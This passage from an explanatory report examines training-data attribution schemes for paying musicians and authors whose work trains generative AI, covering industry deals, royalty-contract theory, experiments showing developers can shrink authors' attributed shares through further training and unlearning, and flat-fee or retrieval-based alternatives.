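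Sureel may also become less neutral. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Warner, one of the three largest record companies, agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel. Sureel is to remain a standalone platform, but Warner would have a financial interest in how it scores Warner's songs against everyone else's.

In Canada, the collecting society SOCAN announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI in July 2026. SOCAN (2026) says that Musical AI analyzes generated music and scores the influence of recordings and compositions separately. The separate scores matter because a recording and its composition often have different owners. SOCAN hasn't started paying members this way. According to SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*, the project is meant to find out whether attribution is "accurate and reliable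 enough" for payment.

### What these systems measure

An attribution score can measure a work's influence during training, its resemblance to the output, or its logged use during generation. Companies' marketing often doesn't make clear which of these they mean.

Sureel seems to have worked on both influence and resemblance. Aykut and Kuhn (2024), in *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)*, describe a patented method that starts while the model is training. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* also says that developers must build Sureel's technology into training, so STIM's license doesn't help collect money from companies such as Suno and Udio for models they trained without that technology. But a Sureel product page describes an image system that seems closer to measuring resemblance, since it encodes the training set and then needs only the user's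 prompt and the generated image. On that page, Sureel promises a percentage for every creator in the training set.

Justia's *Output-based attribution for content, including musical content, generated by an artificial intelligence*, a patent filing, gives a clearer example of scoring by resemblance. The program it describes cuts a generated song into segments, such as the verse and chorus, and converts each one into a list of numbers. It then calculates each creator's payment from the distances between these numbers and those for segments of the training songs.

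Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI and Sureel among the companies that promise to track influence inside the model. But SOCAN's first test uses publicly available outputs, and SOCAN doesn't say whether Musical AI will have access to the models that made them. Without access, Musical AI could only compare the outputs with known songs. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Sony has described a system that similarly falls back on comparing generated music with existing music when the developer won't cooperate.

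Neither Sureel nor Musical AI appears to have published accuracy figures for its attribution. A songwriter whose statement lists a 12% share of a song therefore cannot tell whether the true figure might be 2% or 30%.

Speed is becoming less of a problem, at least for images. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues note in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) that companies typically charge 5 to 10 cents per generated image, while attributing one could cost far more. Their slow method took two hours to compare one image with 100,000 training images, so they used its results to train a program that finds likely sources in seconds. Liu, Serrà and colleagues reduced the time to milliseconds in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), while keeping most of their slower method's accuracy in retraining tests. A program trained this way will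 also tend to repeat the slower method's mistakes.

### Fitting the contract to the accuracy of the scores

Zhang and colleagues ask how much of a creator's pay should depend on an uncertain score. Their contract for creator $j$ combines a fixed fee $f_j$ with a royalty:

$$w_j = f_j + \rho_j\, \hat a_j\, \pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the company's revenue, $\hat a_j$ is the attribution score for the creator's whole catalog, and $\rho_j$ is the royalty rate. The true contribution, $a_j^*$, is the leave-one-out effect of the whole catalog. The "informativeness" of the score measures how well it tracks the true contribution:

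$$I_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat a_j, a_j^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat a_j)}$$

With simple random errors, the informativeness $I_j$ is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a score that is all noise. The recommended royalty rate is $I_j/\alpha_j$, limited to between 0 and 1, where $\alpha_j$ measures how much the creator dislikes uncertain income. For a creator with $\alpha_j = 2$, an informativeness of 0.9 gives a royalty rate of 45%, and 0.05 gives 2.5%. The fixed fee makes up the rest of what the creator needs to accept the deal.

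This recommendation assumes someone wants payments to follow contributions. Zhang and colleagues also show that, in their basic model, a company that cares only about profit would offer a fixed fee and no royalty, even if the scores were perfect. This is because royalties make a creator's income less certain, and the company would have to pay extra to compensate. A collecting society or regulator that wants royalties for reasons of fairness may therefore have to insist on them.

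To find out how informative real scores are, the researchers further trained Stable Audio Open, an open audio generator, on the catalogs of 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each leaving out a different catalog, and compared the models on 200 generated pieces. They tested EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for this type of generator. At most one of the 22 catalogs had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. The scores were negatively related to true contributions for six catalogs with EK-FAC and three with D-TRAK.

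A second experiment used a model that generates musical notes instead of audio, with the catalogs of 100 artists. Neither LoGra nor TRAK was precise enough to set royalties for any of the artists. These tests scored whole catalogs, so grouping an artist's songs evidently doesn't remove enough of the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the loss from inaccurate scores in the audio experiment would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

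The two audio methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. If one method credited an artist with 2% of $1 million in revenue, the artist would earn $2,000 at a 10% royalty rate. With a score 1,000 times smaller, the artist would earn $2. A company could correct the scale by comparing the scores with the results of retraining, but that would require many training runs like the ones in this experiment. Paying equally for each of the top $k$ examples avoids the scale problem, since only the ranking matters, but it discards any useful information about how much more one work contributed than another.

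### How a developer can lower its payments

Zhang and colleagues recommend that creators not report their own scores, because under a royalty contract they could gain by making the scores look steadier than they are. Keating and colleagues start with a stricter arrangement, in which an independent party holds authentic copies of the books, examines the model that users receive, and calculates the payments. They find that the developer can still lower the authors' share, even without knowing which attribution method the independent party uses.

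The researchers trained a small model on 20 popular public-domain books. They treated 15 as owned by authors who were owed money and 5 as free to the developer, and repeated this with five different divisions of the books. The model then wrote continuations of 200 passages. At five points in each continuation, the scorer found the 1,000 most influential training examples and split the payment equally among their owners' examples.

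Next, they trained the model further on the authors' books while making it "unlearn" the free ones, which means adjusting the weights to predict them worse. The combined objective was

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) = L_{\text{authors}}(\theta) - L_{\text{free}}(\theta)$$

with a limit on the size of the unlearning step. Developers have ordinary reasons to use both techniques, for example to improve a model's writing or make it forget unwanted text. A developer could therefore deny that it was trying to reduce payments. It could also reduce them by accident.

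The table shows the authors' share of each dollar and two measures of what the model could still do. "Accuracy" is how often it predicted the next character correctly in unseen text from the authors' books. "Style match" is how often another AI model, shown a continuation and the list of 20 titles, named the book the prompt came from.

| Model | Share under TRAK | Share under LoGra | Accuracy | Style match |
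|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | .681 | .674 |
| Extra training only | $0.65 | $0.67 | .605 | .824 |
| With weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | .580 | .792 |
| With stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | .484 | .821 |

Individual authors could lose even more. In the worst case under TRAK, one author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent. In a separate demonstration, a model trained on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet* kept writing about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10.

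Keating and colleagues say the drop occurs because gradients shrink with the factor $1-p$ as a model learns a text. Suppose the original model gives the next character a probability $p$ of 0.6 in both an author's passage and a free one, so the factor is 0.4 for each. After the additional training, $p$ is 0.95 for the author's passage and 0.1 for the free one, so the factors are 0.05 and 0.9. If nothing else changed, the two passages would have equal scores before the additional training, and the free passage would score 18 times higher after it.

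The same weakness gives rights holders a reason to supply text that models predict poorly. Keating and colleagues cite earlier work in which data providers raised their payments by choosing examples with high loss.

### How serious the problem is

The model in this experiment had about 11 million weights and predicted one character at a time, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The largest cut in payments came with a drop in accuracy from .681 to .484, or 29%, which no developer would accept to save on royalties. Extra training alone lowered the authors' share by 9% under TRAK, but it also lowered accuracy by 11%. Weak unlearning was better for the developer because it left the authors with 36% less while lowering accuracy by 15%.

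Keating and colleagues cite the improved style match to argue that the model kept or increased the value it got from the authors' work. The style match is weaker evidence than the payment results. The researchers suspect that extra training made the model fit the authors' books too closely, and a model that repeats characters' names and familiar phrases could match a book's style while predicting new text worse. They also report accuracy only for the authors' books. A real developer would also care about what the model had forgotten from the free text, especially if that included Wikipedia or public-domain law.

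Stronger unlearning reduced the authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK but only 16.7% under LoGra, so the choice of attribution method matters a lot. Methods that scale all gradients to the same size, such as TrackStar and the image method of Liu, Serrà and colleagues, might resist this kind of manipulation better, but nobody has tested them against it. Sindlinger and colleagues also blamed such scaling for giving high scores to short fragments of text. Keating and colleagues don't claim that every attribution-based payment scheme has this flaw, and they plan to look for defenses.

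Their experiment still shows that an honest, independent scorer isn't enough. The developer controls the model that the scorer examines, and it saves money whenever the scores shift toward text it can use for free. A contract could require the scorer to use a copy of the model saved before the extra training, but that copy wouldn't have written the answers.

### Paying without influence scores

Flat fees don't give a developer this opportunity. Drew Silverstein, president of the music licensing company SourceAudio, calls attribution "flawed in AI" in an IEEE Spectrum article that Jaybirdcom's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* quotes. He prefers a negotiated price at the point of training, paid once or renewed each year. A fee can still reflect an archive's value, because a publisher with many exclusives can ask for more. Zhang and colleagues warn about paying everyone the same.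 In their analysis, creators with distinctive styles tend to leave first under uniform terms, and they are the hardest to replace.

Another option is to divide a pool of money by each rights holder's share of the training data. Water & Music reports that SourceAudio, LANDR and Lemonaide do this, and STIM's equal split of training money is similar. The developer only needs an accurate list of what it used. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, a split by number of books would have given the authors 75 cents of each dollar both before and after the extra training.

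The Chronicle's payment depends heavily on who shares the pool. If its archive has a billion tokens and all the licensed archives together have 20 billion, the Chronicle would get 5% of a $10 million pool, or $500,000. If the developer instead split the pool across an entire 15-trillion-token corpus, the Chronicle would get about $670. Under payment by volume, a routine weather forecast also earns as much as an exclusive of the same length, and publishers can earn more by adding filler.

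Payments based on logged retrieval match actual use more closely. ProRata, a company with an AI search product, offers to share 50% of its revenue with publishers. Wührl and colleagues describe its agreement with an organization that represents 99% of Danish news companies. As with the ILC's license, the payments cover only what the system retrieves while answering.

Even with retrieval logs, a developer that pays for each use can save money by setting its search system to prefer free pages. This is easier to detect than a change in gradients, because an auditor could repeat a sample of searches and check whether the system keeps passing over the Chronicle's story for a free copy. The law firm Venable (2026) similarly recommends "better records, better disclosures, and better payment proxies" for music while technical attribution remains uncertain.
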